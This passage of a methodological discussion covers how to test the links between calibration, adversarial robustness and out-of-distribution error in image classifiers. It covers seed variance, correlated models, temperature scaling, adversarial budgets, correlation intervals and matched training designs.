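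Wenzel and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed. This does not bias the correlations between scores, because both scores come from the same trained network, but it makes comparisons between settings less precise. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. With five runs of each setting, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

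Related networks also make a study look more precise than it is. For 326 independent models, a correlation differs significantly from zero at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.11 in magnitude. But many of the models in the ImageNet study share a design or training recipe. If the 326 were only as informative as 100 independent models, the threshold would be about 0.20, and the correlation of −0.12 between accuracy and calibration error would no longer be significant. The correlation of 0.25 between OOD robustness and calibration error still would be. The fine-tuning study has the same problem on a larger scale, since its 31,000 networks come from only nine pre-trained ones.

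### Requirements for a stronger shared test

A stronger test would report ECE and NLL twice, once from the network's original outputs and once after temperature scaling fitted on separate ID images. Comparing the two would show whether a difference between models, such as the very high calibration error of the vision-language models in the ImageNet study, comes mainly from the scale of their logits. A third value, with the temperature fitted on some of the OOD images, would show how much of the remaining miscalibration a single temperature could correct. Developers could not normally obtain this third value, so it should be used for analysis but left out of the ranking.

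The test should report adversarial error at several budgets, from changes that fool few ordinary networks up to the usual benchmark budgets, and state the norm, the image size and the scale of the colour values. Subtracting classification error from adversarial error at each budget would leave only the mistakes that the attack causes. If the rate of these mistakes still predicted OOD error, that would be much better evidence of a link than a correlation that includes the ordinary mistakes.

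Researchers should report the correlation for each pair of datasets separately, with an interval. For 30 independent networks and an observed correlation of 0.6, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so a difference between two tasks could easily be due to chance. To allow for related networks, researchers can resample whole families of models instead of single models, and resample the test images at the same time. Even with 172 pairs, a plot of all the correlations would show whether an average near zero comes from many weak correlations or from strong ones with opposite signs.

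To identify causes, researchers would need to start from the same pre-trained weights, change one part of the training at a time, and repeat each version with several seeds. They would also need to save copies of each network from early and late in training, since Teney and colleagues found that the trade-off can appear between those stages. Adversarial training at several budgets, label smoothing and augmentation would be good changes to test, because each directly affects at least one of the three scores.

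For PACS, OfficeHome and several other benchmarks, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 from three kinds of pre-trained weights: ordinary supervised weights, weights learned without labels, and CLIP weights. With five seeds per combination, this gives 30 networks per setting. The design separates the effects of architecture and pre-training better than a collection in which each architecture has its own training history, although CLIP differs from the others in its data as well as its method. The trained networks are public, and researchers could score them with the library that Wenzel and colleagues released.

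Publishing the outputs for each image would let others change the number of bins, fit their own temperatures or examine subsets without running the networks again. The matched networks would still need adversarial training for each budget, dataset and seed, which takes the most compute.
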